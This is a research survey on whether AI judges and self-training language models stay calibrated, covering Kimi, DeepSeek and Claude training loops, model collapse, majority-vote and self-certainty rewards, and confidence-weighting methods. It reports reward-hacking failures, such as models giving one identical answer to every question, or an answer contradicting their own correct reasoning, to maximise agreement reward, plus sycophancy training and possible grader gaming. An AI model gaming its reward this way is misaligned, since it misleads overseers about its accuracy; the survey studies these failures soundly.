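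Anthropic still has models judge answers by a constitution. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to create training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses. If each version ranks answers for the next, the training loop runs across generations of models. The announcement doesn't discuss how confident Claude is in its rankings or whether that confidence is calibrated.

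### Kimi K2: a judge that trains on checkable tasks

Some recent systems update the judge while the policy trains. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model with about a trillion parameters that serves as both policy and judge. Part of its reinforcement learning uses tasks with outside checks, such as maths problems with known answers and programs with tests. For other tasks, like creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compares its own answers.

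Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot taught the model to judge with a mixture of public and in-house preference data. The loop then works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The judge, which Moonshot calls the critic, compares them in pairs against a set of rubrics and ranks them.
3. The ranking supplies the reward for training the policy.
4. Meanwhile, the policy's attempts at checkable tasks supply new training data for the critic.

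The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, conversational fluency, and an objective tone. Others forbid specific habits, such as opening with praise for the user's question. Moonshot's staff also wrote some for particular kinds of instruction. Some rubrics are mandatory, but the critic can weigh the rest against its prior preferences.

The fourth step grounds the judge. Moonshot used the model's own success rate to choose maths and logic problems of moderate difficulty, so the critic should see both right and wrong attempts. An answer key can then correct the critic even when it is confident and consistent, which the model's own verdicts can't do.

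This is much less certain to carry over to essays and conversations. Moonshot argues that training on checkable tasks also improves the critic's more subjective judgments, but its report doesn't test the critic on subjective pairs or compare it with a frozen critic. Calibration in particular may not carry over, since the temperature fitted to JEV's verdicts differed widely between two benchmarks.

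Human votes provide an outside check on the finished model. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth overall on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 votes. This suggests the training process as a whole worked, but it doesn't isolate the critic's contribution.

Moonshot's report says that the critic "continuously recalibrates its evaluation standards" as the policy changes. Here "recalibrates" means that Moonshot keeps updating the critic. The report gives no ECE, Brier score or other comparison of the critic's confidence with its accuracy.

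It also doesn't explain how the critic's ranking becomes a numerical reward, which determines whether any doubt survives. Moonshot's training loss compares an answer's reward $r$ with the change in its log-probability. For two answers to the same prompt, the loss is lowest when

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\tau}$$

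where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers and $\tau$ controls how far training can move it. The policy's preference therefore shifts in proportion to the reward gap. If the reward depends only on rank, two neighbouring answers are equally far apart whether the critic saw a near-tie or an obvious winner. If the reward is an average of the critic's probabilities, a near-tie produces a smaller shift.

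Agnihotri and Kapoor state that the Kimi K2 report names better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. The phrase "calibrated uncertainty" appears in an appendix on limitations, but it refers to the model's answers, not the critic's verdicts. Moonshot's rubrics discourage hedges such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. Moonshot acknowledges in the appendix that the model may therefore overstate its certainty, and says that future versions of the framework may handle this with more nuance.

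The limitation still matters for a self-judging model. Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to score confident wording higher, and these rubrics explicitly reward it. A policy trained with them learns to sound certain even when a question has no certain answer. Since the same model is also the critic, it could also overstate any confidence it reports in its verdicts, though Moonshot didn't test this.

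### Kimi K3: a tournament of verdicts

Moonshot released a larger successor in July 2026. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, but doesn't mention the judge. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, an agentic judge, which can take several steps before deciding, writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Tim Rots's independent implementation of *Kimi K3* also includes an "agentic generative reward model" in its post-training code.

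A judge that writes its own rubric can adapt the criteria to each prompt, but the rubric can have the same blind spots as the model because the model wrote it. Agnihotri and Kapoor don't describe what evidence, if any, corrects this judge. They report that Moonshot gives no calibration results for it.

Calibration matters more in a tournament because errors accumulate. Suppose eight answers compete in a knockout and each verdict has an independent 80% chance of being right. The best answer has to win three comparisons, so it wins the tournament only 51% of the time. A developer could work out this figure from calibrated probabilities for each comparison, but couldn't distinguish a 51% result from a 99% one given only the winner. The independence assumption is favorable to the developer, since a judge that dislikes something about the best answer may reject it in every comparison.

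### DeepSeek-V4: the policy as its own reward model

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further in combining the two roles. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself serves as a generative reward model, which reasons about an answer before scoring it. This replaces the usual reward model, which outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning trains the policy's judging directly, alongside its ability to write answers.

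The outside grounding comes from rubrics and a set of human annotations that DeepSeek describes as minimal but diverse. The report doesn't give the number of annotations or explain how they enter the judge's reward. DeepSeek says that the model generalises from them using its own reasoning and that its scoring is "highly robust", but the report gives no measurements of the judge's accuracy or calibration to support this.

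DeepSeek's design recreates the conditions that led Bai and colleagues to clamp the judge's probabilities. A judge that reasons before scoring is usually near certain when it gives the score, and DeepSeek's description includes no clamping, averaging over samples or other way of handling that certainty. This judge also keeps changing, unlike the one in Constitutional AI. If human annotations cover only some kinds of task, its standards can drift undetected on the rest.

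A later stage could pass the judge's confidence on to another model. DeepSeek trains separate specialists in areas such as maths, coding and following instructions, then trains a single model to match more than ten of them. The final model learns from the specialists' full probabilities for each next token, whereas a simpler method would use only the sampled tokens. If this training includes judging tasks, the final model would learn a specialist's overconfidence along with its skill. The report doesn't specify whether judging tasks are included.

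Agnihotri and Kapoor say that none of these systems comes with a report on whether the judge's scores are calibrated. They have an interest in saying this because they are presenting their own calibrated judge, but the Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 reports support their claim.

Training a judge on outside evidence doesn't automatically make it calibrated. Suppose the judge picks answer A with probability $q$, and A is the better answer with probability $p$, given everything the judge can see. If the judge earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward and the slope of that reward are

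$$R(q) = qp + (1-q)(1-p), \qquad \frac{dR}{dq} = 2p - 1$$

When $p$ is 0.6, the slope is 0.2 at every value of $q$, so raising $q$ always increases the expected reward. Training therefore pushes the judge towards picking A every time, although A is better only 60% of the time. The judge's confidence, measured by token probability or by repeated samples, ends up at 1, just as it does with hard self-labels. The outside evidence can still correct the judge when the judge favours the wrong answer, so this training can improve accuracy. To improve calibration as well, the reward must depend on the judge's confidence in its verdict, and neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek describes such a reward.

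## Does confidence outrun accuracy when models learn from their own outputs?

A model's confidence can also drift when it learns from its own outputs without comparing them in pairs. For example, each new model may learn to imitate text the previous one wrote, or a model may answer the same question many times and be rewarded for its most frequent or most confident answers. Experiments with such rewards show some of the clearest cases of confidence rising while accuracy falls, although they involve answers rather than preference judgments.

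### Model collapse

Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 sentences of human text. A model that has learned this rate exactly writes 1,000 sentences, and a new model trains on only those. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase, in which case the new model won't learn it, and neither will models trained only on its outputs. A phrase that appears in one of every ten sentences would almost certainly be included, so this process mainly loses rare text.

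Shumailov and colleagues (2024) called this process "model collapse" in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data*. They demonstrated it in simple statistical models and in a small language model, fine-tuning each generation on the previous one's output. The rarest events, which form the tails of the distribution, disappear first.

Losing the tails makes a model overconfident. Suppose each generation fits a bell curve to 100 samples from the previous curve. The standard (maximum-likelihood) estimate of the variance is 1% too low on average, so after 69 generations the expected variance has halved. The 95% range of a curve with half the true variance contains only 83% of real values.

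The damage depends on whether the old data are kept. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing the data in each generation with adding to them. In its analysis of linear regression, replacement adds the same expected error each time, so ten generations have ten times the error of one. If each new batch is instead added to a collection that still includes the original human data, the tenth batch is a tenth of the collection and adds a hundredth as much error. The total error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which stays below 1.65 however many generations there are.

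In a self-judging loop, the judge can't choose an unusual but excellent answer that the policy no longer writes. Keeping old data helps less with verdicts than with text, because a larger collection doesn't cancel errors the judge repeats across verdicts, such as a preference for a stock phrase. Human preference labels would counteract these errors, but their share of the data shrinks as self-judged pairs accumulate. If a loop starts with 1,000 human-labelled pairs and adds 5,000 self-judged pairs per round, the human-labelled share falls from 17% after one round to 6% after three.

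The causes also differ. Training a model to imitate its own outputs changes it only through errors in sampling and fitting, so a perfect learner with unlimited samples wouldn't change at all. Rewarding some outputs over others changes the model no matter how many samples it draws. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) therefore calls model collapse a related but distinct failure. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) calls it an open question how far the findings on model collapse apply to reinforcement learning. Papers on reinforcement learning also use "model collapse" for a sudden loss of accuracy during training, and the rest of this section uses the term in that sense.

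### Rewarding agreement

Reinforcement learning on maths problems usually rewards answers that match an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the key with a vote. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Training then uses 32 of the responses, each rewarded 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because it trains on the test set questions, without their answers.

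The average reward is the average share of responses that agree with the majority. That share is a common measure of confidence, so a reward curve from this kind of training is also a confidence curve.

The early gains in math were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On another set of competition problems, a smaller model's single answers became more than 20 points more accurate than its majority vote had been before training. If the model had learned to answer each question only from its own votes on that question, its accuracy could not have exceeded that of the starting majority vote.

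Zuo and colleagues explain part of the success by what they call a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose 17 of 100 responses give the same wrong answer, 10 give the right answer, and the other 73 are spread thinly over other wrong answers. The majority label is wrong, but those 73 responses still correctly get a reward of 0, so only 27 rewards are wrong.

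This figure overstates the quality of the training signal, since the only rewarded answer in the example is wrong. The protection also disappears for preference judgments, which have only two options. If the majority is wrong, every wrong verdict gets a 1 and every right verdict gets a 0, so the rewards are no more accurate than the labels.

When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. They attribute the difference to how much the model already knew.

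### Rewarding confidence itself

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, dropped the vote and rewarded the model's confidence directly. Their measure, self-certainty, compares the model's probabilities for each next token with a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely:

$$\text{self-certainty} = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\,p_{ij}\big)$$

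Here $|o|$ and $|V|$ are the numbers of tokens in the output and the vocabulary, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51 and a 99–1 split scores 1.61. The score has no upper limit and doesn't estimate the chance that an answer is right, so you can't calculate an ECE from it.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 maths problems with seven attempts at each. The table compares this reward with rewards based on an answer key and on a vote. LiveCodeBench tests programming, which the training didn't cover.

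| Reward | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Answer key | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Some of these gains come from learning how to present an answer. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0.2% on GSM8K, often producing gibberish, and reached 71.1% with the self-certainty reward. Such a large jump suggests the model could already do much of the maths but couldn't write it down in a usable form. Accuracy can rise quickly as the model learns the format, without any new knowledge, but it has less room to rise after that.

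### When accuracy falls

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward for longer and on larger sets of problems, using 16 problems per step and 32 answers per problem. Accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems peaked at about double its starting level. On two of the three training sets, the majority-vote reward worked about as well as a reward based on an answer key.

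The third training set was DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder problems. At first, accuracy rose about as fast as with an answer key, but it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came before the model had seen every problem once. Training with the answer key kept improving the model beyond that point.

As accuracy fell, agreement between the model's answers suddenly rose. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Giving one answer to everything earns the maximum reward, because every vote is unanimous. If confidence is measured by agreement across repeated samples, such a model's confidence is near 1, so its ECE approaches 1 as its accuracy approaches zero.

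*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on science questions, one about how to prepare a sucrose solution and the other about the maximum speed of a wheel. In both cases the model worked out the right answer in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it got the full reward for confidently giving an answer that contradicted its own correct reasoning.

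A model that reports its confidence as a number could fail in the same way. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *TTCL* that if training pulls the stated number towards an answer's share of the votes, the target rises as more votes agree. The model can end up repeating one wrong answer with a stated confidence near 1.

Labels that change during training seem to be part of the problem. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the accuracy of majority-vote labels kept falling before the model's performance dropped sharply. Removing the wrong labels stabilised training, although finding them requires an answer key. Shafayat and colleagues made training more stable by collecting votes from the starting model once and keeping those labels fixed. The model reached similar accuracy to one trained with updated labels, and its performance did not collapse.

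Fixed labels remove the feedback between the votes and the labels, but a fixed wrong label still makes the model overconfident. Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training on only the easiest third of DAPO. They could choose these problems without an answer key, by measuring how strongly the starting model's votes agreed. This selection probably removes many wrong labels, but it keeps any mistakes the model makes consistently.

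### How far tuning can delay the collapse

He and colleagues tested whether better settings could prevent the fall. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DAPO and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of answers per problem and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

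In a comparison of five rewards, training failed in different ways depending on the reward. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer favours short answers, so the model stopped explaining its work. Rewards for low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, led the model to repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty were the most stable, and neither collapsed within one pass through the training data. In the failing runs, the model became more certain about its next words, but not necessarily more certain that its answer was right.

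The results depended heavily on the starting model. With a majority-vote reward, almost none of the rewards for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B were correct by step 200. For a version of similar size that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, over 80% stayed correct. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved before it collapsed.

He et al. use this pattern to test starting models, counting the steps until fewer than 1% of the rewards are right. At that point, agreement is near 1 and almost every answer is wrong. With settings that speed up collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with an answer key. The test itself requires an answer key to measure the accuracy of the rewards, although the paper describes it as needing none.

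Sharpening helps when a model's most common answers are right, so starting accuracy alone doesn't determine the outcome. A model that is right 40% of the time can improve if its mistakes are scattered, because the right answer is still the most common one. If the other 60% of its answers all agree on one mistake, sharpening makes the model worse.

The number of training problems also matters. When He and colleagues trained the Qwen3 model for 600 steps, training was stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. This may explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, saw mostly gains.

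Stable training can still produce bad calibration. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was almost always wrong at the start. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers were right, and agreement among the model's answers was approaching 1. Accuracy on two other sets of problems improved, so testing only on those would not have revealed that the model had become nearly certain of wrong answers to its training problems.

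### Why wrong labels can still improve a model

Wrong labels can do little harm if their effects cancel out. Each training step combines updates from many problems and applies the result to weights they all share. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) calculated that, at practical batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if other wrong labels push the weights in the same direction.

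To test this, Wilson and colleagues took one set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and calculated how different rewards would change the model. The last column in the table estimates how closely each change would match the change from an answer-key reward if the batch were very large. A value of 1 means the two changes have the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and a negative value means the change works against the answer key. Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.

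| Reward | Wrong rewards | Match with answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key with random errors | 20% | 1.01 |
| Answer key with errors that depend on length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Answer key with errors that depend on length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Separate reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | – | 0.97 |
| Length alone | – | −0.42 |

Random errors in a fifth of the rewards left the direction unchanged. The same number of errors nearly eliminated it when they penalized the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. Majority voting did well because its mistakes were specific to individual problems.

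A judge's preference for long answers or familiar wording is more like the length errors than the random ones. The reward model in the table had a small shared bias and still matched the answer key closely. But these were maths problems, where right answers may differ from wrong ones in ways that a reward model can easily detect, so the result may not hold for essays.

Developers can't tell from votes alone whether an error comes from drawing too few samples or from a bias that would remain with unlimited samples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied majority labels combined with DPO in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. Their method makes smaller changes when a vote is unreliable, which limits the harm from drawing too few samples. It doesn't correct the bias, which developers generally can't identify without outside supervision.

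Shared weights also explain how a model can become more accurate than its own starting majority answers. In a 20-step training run with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Wilson and colleagues tracked 66 hard problems that were not in the training data and on which the model's majority answer was wrong at the start. Training on other problems corrected the majority answer on 13 of them, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would have corrected.

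Most of the gain still came from making single answers agree with a majority that was already right, so the model became more consistent much faster than its majority answers improved. On MATH-500, training on majority votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 points, close to the 26 points from training on an answer key. But it raised the accuracy of the majority answer only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while the answer key raised it to 84.5%.

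Confidence also seems to have grown too fast. During the run with majority voting, the gap between the average reward and the accuracy of single answers grew from 0.09 to 0.15. In a run on the same problems with an answer key, the gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.10.

Even a calibrated model can have this gap, so it is not an ECE. The calibrated judge in the earlier example, with a confidence of 0.6 on every pair, would have a gap of 0.08 because a single sampled verdict is right only 52% of the time. The gap's growth under majority voting is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't measure the size of the calibration error.

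### Why collapse needs many problems

Ding offers a theory of why small training sets are stable and large ones collapse. In its simplest version, every problem has two possible answers, and different problems start out favouring different ones. The model draws three answers to a problem and rewards the majority. If it gives one answer with probability $p$, the average push towards that answer is

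$$F(p) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is zero at 0.5, positive above it and negative below it, so on each problem the model moves towards the answer that is already more likely. But the problems share some weights, and changes to these can make one answer more likely on every problem. While $p$ lies between 0.21 and 0.79, a small shared shift strengthens pushes in the same direction and weakens those in the opposite direction, so the shift grows.

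Whether the model collapses depends on a race. Each problem settles on its own answer and leaves the unstable range, but with more problems, each gets a smaller share of the training and settles more slowly. The shared shift grows at a speed that doesn't depend on the number of problems, because all of them contribute to it. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2\,\ln\big(F^*/F(p)\big)}$$

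where $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared weights affect each problem, $\delta$ is the size of the initial random shift, and $F^*$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096. Here $p$ is the starting probability of the favoured answer. The formula gives a critical number about 27 times higher for a model that starts at 0.75 than for one that starts at 0.60, if the other quantities are the same. Above 0.79, this simple model never collapses, whether or not its answers are right.

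This agrees with He and colleagues' observation that models that start out less certain tend to do worse. Ding also tested the idea in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Forecasts for individual runs were much weaker. They ranked runs by risk, but were correct no more often than always predicting collapse.

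If the theory applies to preference judgments, close comparisons are the most vulnerable, because the model's confidence in them starts near 0.5. The equivalent of answering 0 to every question could be always choosing the first answer or always choosing the longer one. Shuffling the order of the answers would reveal a bias toward the first answer, but not a bias toward the longer one.

### Direct measurements of ECE

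ECE needs careful interpretation when accuracy is changing. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) warns that it can fall during reinforcement learning just because accuracy rises. A model that always reports 0.95 confidence has an ECE of 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.15 when it is right 80% of the time. Falling accuracy can likewise raise ECE when confidence stays the same.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang and colleagues tracked ECE over rounds of self-improvement on all 57 MMLU subjects. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In each round, a model read its previous answer, wrote feedback on it and answered again. They computed confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens.

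The distilled model's ECE started much higher than Llama-2's and stayed high. In both models, high-confidence answers were less accurate after five rounds than after the first. This drop in accuracy is better evidence of overconfidence than the general rise in ECE over the rounds, because the answers being compared have similar confidence.

The reason for the rise in ECE differs between the models. With basic prompts, Llama-2's accuracy fell over the rounds, so its ECE could have risen even if its confidence had stayed the same. The distilled model's accuracy dipped and then improved, but its calibration didn't improve, which is closer to confidence outrunning accuracy. Asking for written reasoning before the answer generally gave a lower ECE, especially in Llama-2.

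Most of these loops change only the prompt text, not the weights. They show that a model can become overconfident by rereading its own answers, but not what happens when it trains on them. Huang and colleagues did fine-tune both models before some of the loops, but on an existing dataset of corrected answers. This made Llama-2 more accurate and lowered its ECE, but with basic prompts it made the distilled model less accurate and gave it one of the highest ECEs in the study. The researchers suspect the dataset suited the weaker model better.

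They also tried correcting the confidence with a fitted temperature. According to the abstract, correcting it after every round works best, but according to the introduction, a single correction after the last round is better. The results support the introduction, since a single correction at the end gave a markedly lower ECE than correcting before the first round or after every round. In Llama-2, those two alternatives even left ECE higher than self-improvement without correction. Correcting once at the end probably works better because each round of feedback changes the confidence that an earlier correction was fitted to.

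Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with a deliberately bad reward. The model gained 1 point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, lost 1 for contradicting it, and gained up to half a point for confident wording. After 750 training steps, Sahoo measured the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options in 1,000 MMLU questions.

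After training, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.103, compared with 0.097 for the original model. A difference at least this large would be fairly common by chance (p = 0.38), so the result doesn't establish the collapse named in the paper's title. Accuracy also fell by 0.7 percentage points, which could account for the whole increase in ECE without any rise in confidence. The effect may have been small because the original model tended to resist the planted answers. The reward came from Sahoo's rules, not from the model's own judgment.

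Sahoo then fitted a correction to each model's probabilities using 200 questions with known answers. On the remaining 800, the sycophantic model's ECE fell from 0.107 to 0.042. A model fine-tuned on ordinary trivia questions reached 0.037, so Sahoo argues that some damage remained. But the original model's ECE was 0.060 after the same correction, higher than both fine-tuned models, so the comparison gives little reason to think the sycophantic reward caused lasting damage.

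Both studies measured confidence in multiple-choice answers, not in preference judgments. A comparable test of a self-judging loop would give the judge the same labelled pairs after every round, show each pair in both orders, and report average confidence and accuracy separately. A judge that had become more certain could have the same ECE as one that had become less accurate.

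## Can a model use its own doubt to keep itself calibrated?

If a model tends to be unsure when it is wrong, a self-judging loop could use that doubt to decide which verdicts to trust, without an answer key or human votes. The loop can only catch mistakes the model has doubts about, so its usefulness depends largely on how many of the model's mistakes are of that kind.

### Doubt that a verdict leaves out

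The best evidence that a judge's doubt is usable comes from its internal activations. *Calibrating LLM Judges* trained a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a judge's activations into a probability that its verdict is right. The paper trained the probe on pairs with outcomes known from human votes or checkable tasks, then tested it on two benchmarks not used in training. The table gives the ECE of pairwise verdicts, which is a direct measure of calibration.

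| Judge | JudgeBench, stated confidence | JudgeBench, probe | RewardBench, stated confidence | RewardBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.119 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.145 | 0.077 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.107 | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.106 |

The probe did better on the hard pairs of JudgeBench and worse on the easy pairs of RewardBench, where its confidence was too low. The verdicts it gave the highest confidence were also more accurate than those with the highest stated confidence. This is evidence that the probe can detect mistakes, which a low ECE alone wouldn't show. The activations therefore held some information about errors that was missing from the stated confidence.

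Perceptual tasks, such as judging a difference in contrast or size, provide similar evidence. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemma 3 12B's confidence predicted whether its answers were right even among items of similar difficulty, so its confidence reflected more than how hard an item was.

The probe needed thousands of labelled verdicts, however. Three training methods try to use a model's doubt without any.

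### Requiring two judgments to agree

Zhou and colleagues, who found that a model's prompted verdicts and its implicit reward picked different winners about half the time, treat such disagreement as a warning. Their method, Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, handles each pair as follows:

1. The model judges the pair with two different prompts, each in both answer orders, and the method averages the four probabilities.
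2. The implicit reward gives another probability for the same pair.
3. If both favour the same answer, DPO trains on that answer as the winner. If they don't, DPO skips the pair.
4. If either judgment gives its favourite a probability above 0.7, an extra loss pulls the other judgment towards the same answer.

Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for three rounds of 4,000 prompts each. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%. On RewardBench, verdicts were more accurate when the two judgments agreed than when either was used alone. The researchers measured the quality of the policy and the accuracy of the judge, but not calibration.

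The extra loss probably makes calibration worse. Let $p$ be the probability that the confident judgment gives its favourite, and $q$ the probability that the other judgment gives the same answer. The loss adds the divergence between the two to the entropy of $q$, and the entropy cancels:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + H(q) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This loss is linear in $q$ and falls as $q$ rises whenever $p$ is above 0.5, so it is lowest when $q$ is 1, not when $q$ equals $p$. If $p$ is 0.7, the loss is 0.61 when $q$ is also 0.7 and 0.36 when $q$ is 1. Zhou and colleagues included the entropy term to stop both judgments from settling at 0.5, but as a result, moderate confidence in one judgment trains the other towards certainty. Once both are above 0.7 for the same answer, each pushes the other towards 1, whether or not the answer is better.

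Agreement is also useful evidence only while the two judgments can make different mistakes, but this loss trains them to make the same ones. CREAM's judges, for example, agreed far more often than they were right. But agreement showed no loss of reliability over three rounds of training here. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the verdicts on which both judgments agreed became more accurate with each round.

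A developer may not need the extra loss. When Zhou and colleagues left it out of the last round, the win rate was 22.7%, compared with 24.9% when they kept it, but the model had already trained with it for two rounds.

### Rewarding confident answers

In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) use a model's confidence to rank its answers. The model writes ten answers to a question, each starting with a different token. The method finds the final result in each answer and measures the difference in probability between the model's two most probable tokens at every position in it. If the top token has a probability of 0.90 and the next 0.05, the gap is 0.85. Answers with a larger average gap rank higher.

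The researchers used these rankings either to train the policy directly with DPO or to train a reward model for PPO. They report that the method improves calibration, which they measured for the model's confidence in its answers rather than in its verdicts.

| Model and test | Accuracy, before and after PPO | ECE before | ECE after PPO | ECE after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MultiArith | 79.4%, 78.1% | 0.208 | 0.184 | 0.251 |
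| Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | 53.7%, 58.6% | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1%, 98.8% | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.105 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6%, 88.1% | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ARC Easy | 97.0%, 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5%, 61.1% | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |

ECE fell in four of the six tests with PPO and rose in five of the six with DPO. DPO's results are what we would expect from training on hard labels.

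The improvements with PPO mostly don't show that the model learned to be less confident in its wrong answers. The largest improvement was on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. Gemma got 97% of these right, so its ECE would have been 0.03 with full confidence in every answer. Its actual ECE of 0.161 must have come mainly from too little confidence, which a reward for confidence would correct. Phi-2's accuracy rose by 6.7 points while its ECE fell by 5.5, so its ECE could have fallen without any drop in confidence. On GSM8K, Qwen's final ECE of 0.419 was slightly worse than the 0.414 it would have had with full confidence in every answer. The exception is MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, where Qwen's ECE fell even though its accuracy didn't rise.

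Confidence contained information about quality. On pairs of maths answers from RewardBench, the reward models trained only on confidence rankings chose the better answer 76% and 81% of the time, compared with 97% for reward models trained on human preferences. These figures measure the accuracy of the comparisons and don't show whether they were calibrated.

Van Niekerk and colleagues ran only one round of training. They warn that the method may reinforce errors the model is already confident about, and that many rounds could make a model more confident while moving it further from what people want.

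### Giving doubtful verdicts less weight

Wei, Wang and colleagues keep the doubtful verdicts but train on them less. In *Confidence-Orchestrated Self-Evolution against Uncertain LLM Feedback* (2026), they present a method called COSE, in which one model writes questions, checks that they are valid, answers them and judges the answers. The judge's score for an answer is its reward, and the method multiplies the resulting update by a weight:

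$$w = \text{clip}\big(v\,c_V\,c_J,\; 0.1,\; 1\big)$$

Here $v$ is the model's rating of the question, $c_V$ is its confidence in that rating, and $c_J$ is its confidence in its verdict on the answer. The clip keeps the weight between 0.1 and 1. In an example from the paper, a confident verdict on a correct answer gets a weight of 0.67, and a doubtful approval of a wrong answer gets 0.10. But a confident approval of a wrong answer would also get 0.67, and a smaller weight only slows the effect of a wrong verdict.

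The confidence formula may hide most of the judge's doubt. It takes the entropy of each token the judge writes, divides it by the largest entropy possible, subtracts the result from 1, and averages over all the tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a judge split evenly between two tokens still gets a confidence of 0.94 at that point, and the more predictable tokens around it raise the average. The doubtful verdict in the example has a confidence of 0.31, which would require the judge to be as unsure at a typical token as if it were choosing among more than 3,000 equally likely ones.

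Wei and colleagues tested COSE on four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 46.6% to 86.5% on general reasoning and from 53.6% to 79.6% on maths, but only from 44.1% to 48.3% on code. The reasoning and maths answers were graded by another language model, GPT-4.1 nano, and the code by tests. Wei and colleagues argue that feedback on code is more reliable, which leaves less for confidence weighting to improve. Qwen3-0.6B may also have learned to write answers that a small grader accepts. One reason to suspect this is that its score on GPQA rose from 30% to 83%, close to the 85% of a model nearly seven times its size.

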